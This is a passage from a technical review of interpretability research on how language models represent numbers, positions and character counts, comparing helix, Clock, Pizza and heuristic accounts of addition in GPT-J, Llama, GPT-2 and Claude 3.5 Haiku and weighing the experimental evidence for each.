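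The MLPs matter more. Restoring just 11 of the 28, all in layer 14 or later, achieved 95% of the effect of restoring all of them. Path patching separates an MLP's direct effect on the answer scores from its effect through later layers. MLPs 14 to 18 act mostly through later layers, and helix($a+b$) fits their outputs increasingly well from one layer to the next. From MLP 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect is direct. This change is the main reason for dividing the work into building the answer and reading it out.

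Single neurons change at about the same place. Using an approximation based on gradients, Kantamneni and Tegmark picked out the 4,587 neurons with the most influence, about 1% of the total. With every other neuron fixed at its average, GPT-J still got 80% of the prompts right. They then modelled the input to each of these neurons as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{T}\sum_{t} c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T},$$

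where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each neuron has 27 adjustable constants, fitted to its behaviour on the sums. Patching in these modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance that the real ones gave. In MLPs 14 to 18 the terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate, and in the later MLPs the terms in $a+b$ do, as the proposed order requires.

The 75% figure would be more informative if the paper had also fitted another formula with as many constants. The neurons' spectra are still useful evidence. Across all the sums, the most common periods in $a+b$ were again 2, 5, 10 and roughly 100. The sums run from 0 to 198, so a wave with period 100 completes almost two turns, whereas smoothness would favour a period of about 200. This is some evidence for the large circle in GPT-J too, at least for answers.

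### The step nobody isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how the MLPs turn two helices into one. The obvious way to add angles uses the identity

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$

with a similar one for the sine. Both need products of a coordinate of $a$ and a coordinate of $b$. Attention heads cannot supply these by copying the two helices to the same token, because the residual stream only adds vectors.

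On the circle with period 10, 17 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. Adding the two points as vectors gives a vector at 270°, but the answer, 55, belongs at 180°. The length of the summed vector also depends on how far apart the points are. If the numbers' last digits differ by 5, as with 12 and 37, the points are opposite each other and cancel. The MLPs therefore have to do something nonlinear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity above, but could not isolate that calculation. They also note that small transformers can add angles in another way, known as the Pizza algorithm.

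This is a large gap for a claim about an algorithm. The experiments show what goes into the middle MLPs and what comes out, so "Clock" so far describes those inputs and outputs more than the calculation between them. The results are consistent with rotation, but also with a memorized table for combining last digits plus an estimate of size.

Llama 3.1 8B fits the account less well. The helix works for its input numbers, but helix($a+b$) has noticeably less effect at the last token than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may allow other methods of addition. In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other.

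Such a neuron could form the products in the identity directly, with one reading for each number. Feucht and colleagues found something close to this in layer 18 of Llama, where 28 neurons fall into separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 take one number from the first reading and the other number from the second. On plain sums such as 6 + 8, all 28 mix both numbers in both readings, so the multiplication does not follow the identity exactly. GPT-J's MLPs have no gates, so they would have to form the same products another way.

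## Rival accounts of addition and later tests

Researchers first found addition by rotation in networks small enough to analyze completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these first and answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking.

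The trained embeddings had noticeable power at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them. These waves complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. For each frequency $\omega$, the network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, combines them into $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$, and gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

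The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise would reverse their order. If all five frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Smoothness cannot explain these circles, because it favours waves with one or two cycles. At 52 cycles, consecutive numbers lie 166° apart. The task gives no advantage to waves with so few cycles, since multiplying every number by 14 (modulo 113) keeps the addition table valid but separates neighbouring numbers.

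Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten corresponding sine and cosine directions from the MLP's output, the network did worse than random guessing.

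### The same circles without rotation

A network can also add with circles in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A gave every token equal attention. Both learned circular embeddings, but Model A simply averages the two points:

$$\frac{p_a+p_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

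This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. On a clock face, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is 10 + 3 on a clock. The network can double the angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. An ordinary MLP computes absolute values easily, so this method avoids the multiplication that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues call it the Pizza algorithm, because the network works out which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. Its score is

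$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The Pizza therefore cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, on this clock face, but the Clock can.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with distance irrelevance, which is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A low value suggests a Pizza. Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, checks whether a small change to the vector of $a$ affects a score in the same way as the same change to the vector of $b$. The effects should match in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock.

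| Measure | Model A (equal attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was left in Model A's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in the scores of a perfect Pizza, because the two formulas differ only by one factor, so the 75% is weak evidence for a Clock.

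Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the helix for $a+b$ at the equals sign as "compelling evidence" that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of $a+b$, which weakens the case for a Clock. A better test would be whether GPT-J's score for the right answer drops when the last digits of $a$ and $b$ differ by 5, since those digits are opposite each other on the circle with period 10.

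Modular addition does not require circular embeddings either. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some networks that added perfectly had embeddings shaped like lines or Lissajous curves, and researchers have not yet explained how those networks add.

### One algorithm behind both?

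McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In addition modulo 66, a wave with 11 cycles repeats exactly every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave repeats about every 6.1 numbers, and the neuron responds almost equally to numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers spaced this way an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer to one set, and with enough frequencies, only the right answer belongs to all the sets.

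Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in all three kinds of network. Networks trained modulo 66 also tended to use waves that repeat exactly. The theorem is less accurate about how many frequencies a network needs. With five equally strong frequencies, the right answer in Nanda and colleagues' network would lead by about 48% of its own score. To guarantee that lead with 90% probability, the theorem requires 15 randomly chosen frequencies.

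The template fits almost any network that combines several waves. It does not specify how a network gets from the angles of $a$ and $b$ to the angle of $a+b$. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step, and nobody has isolated it in GPT-J.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined that step in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the first-layer MLP neurons by frequency and ran PCA on the inputs to each group, over all pairs of numbers. In a Clock, the inputs would depend only on $a+b$ and form a ring. Instead, they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two components explained over 99% of the variance. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with equal attention gave nearly indistinguishable results. Moisescu-Pareja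 and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

That is hard to reconcile with Model B, whose scores barely depended on $a-b$. But the disc describes the input to the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured the network's output, and the steps in between may even out the differences. A disc is also compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the MLP's output contains products of sines and cosines, because applying a nonlinear function to $\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b$ creates such products.

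Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to neurons in GPT-J's middle MLPs consist mainly of separate waves in $a$ and $b$, much like the inputs in these small networks. A Pizza-like step is therefore at least as plausible in GPT-J as direct multiplication. If GPT-J uses such a step, it would still add using circles, but "rotation" would describe only the result.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

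Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from single neurons instead of shapes. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 1,000, about 200 MLP neurons (1.5%) in each of the upper 16 layers were enough for nearly full performance.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron important to the models' arithmetic responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are odd. The researchers compiled a list of such patterns and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each add a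 little to the right answer's score, rather than a general algorithm or memorized sums.

Ablation supports the claim that these neurons matter. Silencing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at the end of training and at every earlier stage tested.

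The 91% figure is weaker evidence. A neuron counted as matching a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the problems that fit the rule, and the researchers had chosen the rules by looking at neurons. They acknowledge that human categories may bias the result. A comparison with unimportant neurons would show how easily any neuron can meet this criterion.

Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism, but many of their heuristics would also be expected if a model added on circles. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(a+b-5)/10)$ and the neuron responds only when this value is large. A plot of its activations would show the rule "the answer ends in 4, 5 or 6". A model that adds angles using ordinary neurons would therefore look like a collection of remainder rules when examined one neuron at a time, as the small Pizza networks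 would. To that extent, the two accounts describe the same neurons at different levels.

The accounts differ on whether the neurons are coordinated. If a model adds on a circle, neurons with the same period should cover different parts of it, and their outputs should add up to one vector pointing at the answer. A bag of unrelated rules need not have either property. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that fail to respond to some problems their rule should cover. On average, Llama had more neurons whose rules matched the problem when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but these neurons raised the right answer's score less. Both unrelated rules with gaps and noisy circles would produce this pattern.

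The range heuristics are harder to reconcile with the fitted helix. Its circles have periods of 100 or less, so a neuron that responded to answers between 150 and 180 based on these circles would also respond to answers between 250 and 280. Adding the helix's straight line wouldn't fix this, because it only makes the response rise or fall steadily from one repetition to the next. A neuron could pick out a single range if the numbers lay on a smooth curve that bends slowly through several dimensions. This is another reason to doubt that the part of the representation that changes slowly as numbers increase is just a line and one large circle.

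### August as the number 8

Feucht and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model that has a circular representation but does not rotate it to add. To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B adds 8 and 6 and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway round its circle of months.

To find where the addition happens, they trained small sets of directions that each isolate one quantity, such as the starting month. Copying only the starting-month directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting item worked over 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the sum worked almost every time. The inputs to ordinary addition problems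 behaved similarly, so the four tasks appear to share a mechanism in this layer. Probes could not reliably find the months' own circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was finished.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the model's internal results between tasks. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying results from months questions into an addition prompt produced different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. The model must therefore add before it wraps the sum round to a month. When the model had named the wrong month, copying its internal result into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors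 on months come from converting the sum into a month.

These experiments show that the tasks share directions, but not that the directions form circles. To test whether they do, Feucht and colleagues used probes for the angle of a sum, trained only on plain addition, to set new angles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The models' answers generally shifted towards the intended ones.

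The neurons give more direct evidence of coordination. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in layer 18 by how strongly each writes to the directions that carry the sum, without considering their periods. Silencing these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The smaller drop came mostly from errors on sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably misses some neurons with long periods.

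The neurons nevertheless fell into groups by period, and each group wrote to the circle with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs within a group add up to a vector that points roughly at the angle for 22. One neuron with period 5 responds to whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but in this layer, at least, the neurons in a group work together to compute a position on a circle.

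### Does steering rule out an artifact?

In its article on these results, Goodfire argues that steering proves the circles "are not artifacts of visualization or dimensionality reduction". But the steering worked only at an unnatural strength, with Feucht and colleagues setting the radius of each circle to ten times its usual value. They say the need for such a large change suggests that the circles may not be enough to override the rest of the model's computation. In a footnote, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

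Steering shows that the probes' directions affect the answer and that different angles produce different answers. If the directions were irrelevant by-products of fitting, even a large change along them should not have selected the intended month so consistently. The directions also came from probes, not PCA, so the usual objection to PCA plots does not apply.

The experiment doesn't show that the model's own vectors lie on circles. A linear probe can place even ten unrelated digit vectors on a circle, and a large push towards the angle for 4 would then favour the vector for 4 over the others. The experiment also changed several periods at once, so it doesn't show that each circle is necessary. A more convincing test would use the natural radius and change one circle at a time. If only the circle with period 5 changed, for example, the sum should keep its parity.

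The neurons are therefore better evidence than the steering against an artifact. Their activity at natural strength repeats at the expected periods, although nobody selected them for that. Silencing the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to the numbers on either side, which have the opposite parity. If the representation only changed gradually from one number to the next, there would be no reason to expect neurons with these periods.

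Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, and only in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test how the model converts a sum of 14 into February, or how it answers subtraction questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

### What wrong answers reveal

Errors on long sums point to a quantity that the helix account leaves out. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left and must anticipate each carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this continuous value with some noise before rounding it down. If so, errors should cluster where the value is close to a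 whole number, and they did. A curve with one noise setting explained 80% of the variation in error rates.

Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the carry and the column sum from the last layer, then combined the readings to correct the model's digits. Using the true carry raised accuracy on individual digits to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. A smoothly changing quantity can therefore be part of a calculation, in which case a smooth curve in a plot of it would not be a mere artifact.

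Their evidence against a circle of digits is less convincing. They say that 0 and 9 lie far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours, and that this prevents errors from wrapping round. But if a column adds up to 9, a carry of 1 changes its digit from 9 to 0, so under their own account those two digits must be as easy to confuse as any other neighbours. They also studied mainly the last layer, where the vectors already reflect the digit the model is about to write, so earlier layers could still use a circle.

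Larger models also make errors when carrying. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), borderline carries and misaligned digits account for 88% of addition errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 63% in GPT-5 and 92% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiments on GPT-J avoided both problems by keeping each sum within one token.

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry curve fitted the errors worse than a flat line did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one.

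| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

A random wrong digit has the right parity in four cases out of nine, or 44%. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks parity separately from the exact digit, which would fit separate circles with periods of 2 and 10. If Qwen used only a circle with period 10, most wrong digits should be off by 1, which changes the parity.

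The result fits a helix for the whole product somewhat less well. A wave with period 2 in the product would preserve the parity of the units digit, not the tens digit. But in the units column, 89.8% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors had the right parity, only modestly above the 79.1% expected from its tendency to write even digits. Preserving the tens digit's parity would require either a wave with period 20 in the product or a separate wave with period 2 for each digit the model writes.

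Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the study does not test the helix account directly. Llama and Gemma showed no parity effect, but this is only weak evidence against the account because they got so few problems right that much of their output may have been close to guessing. Bolton and colleagues propose training probes to check whether Qwen's parity signal survives when its signal for the exact digit fades, and using activation patching to test whether the model relies on the parity signal.

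## Interventions on position and character-count curves

If GPT-2's position helix helps the model look back a fixed distance, the previous-token heads should depend on the helix. These attention heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one, and GPT-2 uses them when it copies phrases from earlier in a text. After plotting the helix, Yedidia ran experiments on these heads in GPT-2 small.

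### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Yedidia first replaced the rows of the position table with averages over blocks of ten, so that ten consecutive tokens received the same position vector. This barely changed the model's output. When a prompt asked for the string "apple orange" or "orange apple", the model still assigned the correct first word over 99% probability. Its main previous-token heads attended almost exactly as before. Performance started to break down only with blocks of 50 or 100 positions.

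GPT-2 therefore doesn't need the table to tell neighbouring tokens apart. The experiment provides less evidence about the helix because it leaves the helix mostly intact. Averaging over blocks of ten lowers the amplitude of a wave with a period of 250 tokens by only 0.3%.

The missing positional detail comes from the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early-layer heads that spread their attention evenly over the preceding text can leave a trace of each token's position. When Yedidia stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3, the strongest previous-token head, in layer 4, lost its regular pattern.

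To isolate this extra position information, Yedidia ran the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector. By layer 2, the resulting vectors formed a second helix. Its three main directions were within about 10° of those of the positional embedding table, but the curve was different, which fits Song and Zhong's evidence that the layers add position information.

The previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3 use this second helix in an unexpected way. One might expect the query to point at the target position on the curve. Instead, it points along the curve's tangent. On a circle with $p_n = (\cos\omega n, \sin\omega n)$, the two methods give a token at position $n$ the scores

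$$\cos\omega(n-m) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\omega(n-m),$$

where $m$ is the current position. Near $n = m$, neighbouring tokens differ by about $\omega^2/2$ with the first method and by $\omega$ with the second. If the circle turns once in 512 tokens, these differences are 0.00008 and 0.012. The tangent is about 160 times more sensitive, which removes much of the precision problem in the look-back argument.

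With the tangent method, attention scores near the current token rise with position. The model blocks attention to all tokens after the current one, and the heads give low scores to tokens that match the current one, including the current token itself. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. The method works less well when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the heads give both copies low scores.

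This trick would work with a straight line instead of a helix, because the head only has to favour the latest token other than the current one. A coil makes the local slope steeper for vectors of the same length, but $\sin\omega(n-m)$ peaks again three-quarters of a turn back. Adding a steady upward slope of at least $0.22\,\omega$ per token keeps all earlier positions below the current one. A helix's advancing coordinate can supply this slope, but so can any smooth path with an overall drift.

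The early heads depend on fine detail in the second helix. Averaging this helix in blocks of ten just before layer 2 badly disrupted a previous-token head in that layer. The same averaging just before layer 4 had little effect on the strongest head, which mainly combines signals from the earlier heads.

### Position scores in the first layer

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found a similar bias towards recent tokens in GPT-2 small's first layer. They worked from the weights alone, expanding each head's attention score into six terms. Two of these depend on position but not on the words, apart from a scaling factor:

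$$\frac{b \cdot p_j}{\sigma_j} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the position vectors of the current and the earlier token, $b$ and $W$ come from the head's weights, and the $\sigma$ values come from layer normalization. The first term rises almost steadily with $j$, while the second oscillates, as expected when the similarities between position vectors oscillate.

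A softmax converts the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to 1. Nearly all the weight from the two terms then falls on nearby tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears. The distant peaks of the wave therefore have little effect, although its nearest peak also adds weight to recent tokens. On real text, one head followed this prediction closely at position 500. Another attended mostly to the current token because its scores for matching words outweighed the position terms.

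Kamoda and colleagues also attribute the outlier at position 1,023 to a lack of training. They explain position 0 by its unusually large variance. Normalization therefore shrinks its negative score towards zero, and they suggest that this makes the first token a default target for attention.

Later heads can also get position from earlier heads' attention patterns. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) examined the heads that copy initials when GPT-2 completes a three-letter acronym. In separate experiments, the researchers swapped the position vectors of the relevant tokens and swapped how strongly earlier heads attended from those tokens to the start of the text. That attention generally weakens further into the text, so it indicates position. They concluded that the copying heads rely mainly on this attention rather than on the position vectors.

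### Deleting the helix's main directions

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, comes closest to removing the helix, by deleting the top two principal directions of the position table from the residual stream at the input of every layer and before the final output. The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so the fall in its loss on the second block measures how well it copies. The table shows how much of this improvement each deletion eliminated.

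| Model | Two main position directions | Two random directions | Two directions chosen by Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31.3% | 0.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.3% | 1.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 2.0% | 0.1% | 81.8% |

Wang's method starts with the ten directions that the model's heads share most. From these, it picks the two that the position table uses most relative to the word embeddings. In all six models tested, this pair differed from the table's top two directions in at least one dimension.

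The larger models can evidently copy without the two main directions of their position tables, while GPT-2 small partly depends on them. However, Wang left the third direction of the helix in place, and the prompts covered only the first quarter of the 1,024 positions. The large effect of deleting Wang's own pair can't be attributed to position alone, because the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, that loss rose by 1.6 nats, compared with 0.4 for deleting the two main position directions.

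None of these experiments tests whether the three helix dimensions are sufficient. One could test this in GPT-2 small by keeping only those three dimensions, which removes the remaining tenth of the positional embedding table's variance, and measuring how well the model still works. One could then compare the result with that of a smooth curve without a coil in the same three dimensions.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

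The evidence that a model uses a curve is better for the number of characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Tokens don't specify their lengths, so the model has to add up the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compute whether the next word fits. No position table contains this character count, so the model must build the curve itself.

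In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten more characters, so the model should start a new line. The general analysis used prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually broke lines in the right places.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters. As with years, this accuracy doesn't mean that the counts lie on a line.

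Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components explained 95% of their variance. The first three traced something like a helix, and the next three a more complicated twist. Six components would also explain about 91% of the variance of a random walk, so the 95% is not unusual.

Gurnee and colleagues also used a dictionary method that breaks the model's internal vectors into features, each active on only some inputs. Ten features tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. They compare these features to place cells in the brain. PCA turns overlapping bumps of activity like these into waves, as it did with the simulated place cells of Dordek and colleagues, so these ten features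 would be enough to produce a helix-like plot.

### Changing the count

In the ablation, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading components of the count vectors to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for a count of $c$ characters, the altered vector is

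$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this change to the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, setting the tokens' counts six characters apart to keep them consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vectors was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

The model therefore uses information in this subspace to decide where to break lines. A probe alone could not show this. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra examined counting errors in two 30-billion-parameter models and found that a linear probe could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly.

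The substitution provides little evidence about the curve's shape. Because the replacement vectors were the model's own averages, it would work equally well if the 150 vectors lay on a helix, an irregular ripple or a nearly straight path. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patches were more informative because they replaced number vectors with points calculated from a formula and compared several formulas.

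For a similar comparison with character counts, one could give the model the midpoint between the vectors for 20 and 80 characters. This point would represent 50 if the vectors were evenly spaced along a straight line, but on a strongly curved path it would lie well away from the vector for 50, and the model's line-break predictions might become less certain.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by changing the text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark locations in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with the largest effects mostly looked like code or delimiters. This result links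 the counting heads to the model's behaviour, but again does not depend on the shape of the curve.

### Why the count curve ripples

The count vectors show ringing, as do the rows of GPT-2's position table. The ringing appears in the average vectors, in the directions of the ten features, and in probes trained to identify each count. Gurnee and colleagues again attribute it to fitting a narrow similarity pattern into a few dimensions.

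The five-dimensional example of a ring kept the constant wave and the two slowest pairs. With the slowest $K$ pairs instead, the similarity at angle $\theta$ is proportional to

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos k\theta = \frac{\sin\left((K+\tfrac12)\theta\right)}{\sin(\theta/2)}.$$

The similarity first reaches zero at $360/(2K+1)$ degrees, where $K$ is the number of pairs of dimensions. This is 72° in five dimensions and about 51° in seven. Each additional pair makes neighbouring values easier to distinguish and adds another ripple to the similarity curve.

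From layer 0 to layer 3 of Haiku, the probes' similarity peaks become narrower and the secondary peaks become higher, as this account predicts. A narrower peak lets the model estimate the count more precisely.

Gurnee and colleagues simulated points on a sphere and showed that ripples can arise without anyone choosing waves in advance. Each point attracts six neighbours on each side, a range chosen to roughly match the probes' typical error of five characters. Narrowing this range or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

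"Optimal" here means optimal for a chosen pattern of similarity and number of dimensions. The argument explains why a model that has to separate 150 counts in six dimensions would have a rippled curve, but not why Haiku uses about six dimensions, and it doesn't require the curve to be a helix.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared PCA with a decomposition into Fourier waves. With the same number of components, the waves explained at most 10% less variance, which they consider close because fixed waves can't represent the widening ranges at higher counts. For comparison, the table shows the shares of variance for a random walk when the Fourier waves complete whole cycles over the sequence.

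| Components | PCA | Fourier waves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 76.0% | 10.5 points |
| 6 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 8.0 points |

Haiku's curve is closer to the Fourier waves than a random walk would be when two components are compared. With six components, however, a gap of up to 10% would not distinguish the curve from a random walk, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the curve consists of circles.

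### Sliding one curve along another

The attention heads that detect the end of a line provide better evidence about the curve's shape. Haiku represents line width on a second curve at the line-break token. It has to compare the current character count with this width to detect that a line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width, then passed the probe vectors through the weights of one of these "boundary heads". If $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ the vector for a width of $k$, the head compares

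$$W_Q c_i \quad\text{with}\quad W_K w_k,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are its query and key matrices. Before this transformation, the most similar pairs had equal values ($i = k$), but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After it, the best matches had a similarity close to 1 and the width was slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full. Another head from the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such alignment.

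A single matrix achieves this offset across many line widths, so it must shift the whole curve along itself. Most rippled curves don't allow this. In six dimensions, six independent steps from one count to the next determine a linear map. A curve through 150 counts has another 143 steps, which on an arbitrary curve need not follow that map. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curves in their sphere simulation generally don't permit such a shift, although they ripple and ring.

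A linear map can move every point on a curve made of sine and cosine pairs by an angle $\alpha$ around the ring. It rotates the first pair by $\alpha$, the second by $2\alpha$, and so on. The ringing argument leads to such a curve when similarity depends only on distance around a ring. Character counts form an open sequence and their spacing changes, so Haiku's map can only approximate this rotation.

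Approximate shifts are also possible on curves that are merely smooth, as the linear rule for a random walk showed. But the analyst fits the map in that test, while Haiku learned its boundary heads during training. Their alignment is therefore evidence that the model uses the curve's shape, specifically that the curve can slide along itself, and not only the information in its subspace. This property is weaker than being a helix with a fixed period.

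Boundary heads with different offsets work together, usually in groups of about three. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Another varies most between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Their sum traces an evenly spaced curve, and two components explain 92% of the variance in the vectors for characters remaining. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace mainly harmed line-break predictions, and substituting other values changed the model's decision in the "aluminum" prompt. These interventions changed the result of the comparison but not the heads' offsets. A more direct test of the offsets would be to change one and check whether the model breaks lines correspondingly earlier or later.

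Attention heads also build the original count curve. In layer 0, each counting head attends to the last line break until a certain number of tokens have followed it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head estimates the character count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the heads shift their attention at different points, so their outputs add up to a curve. Five such heads together estimate the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

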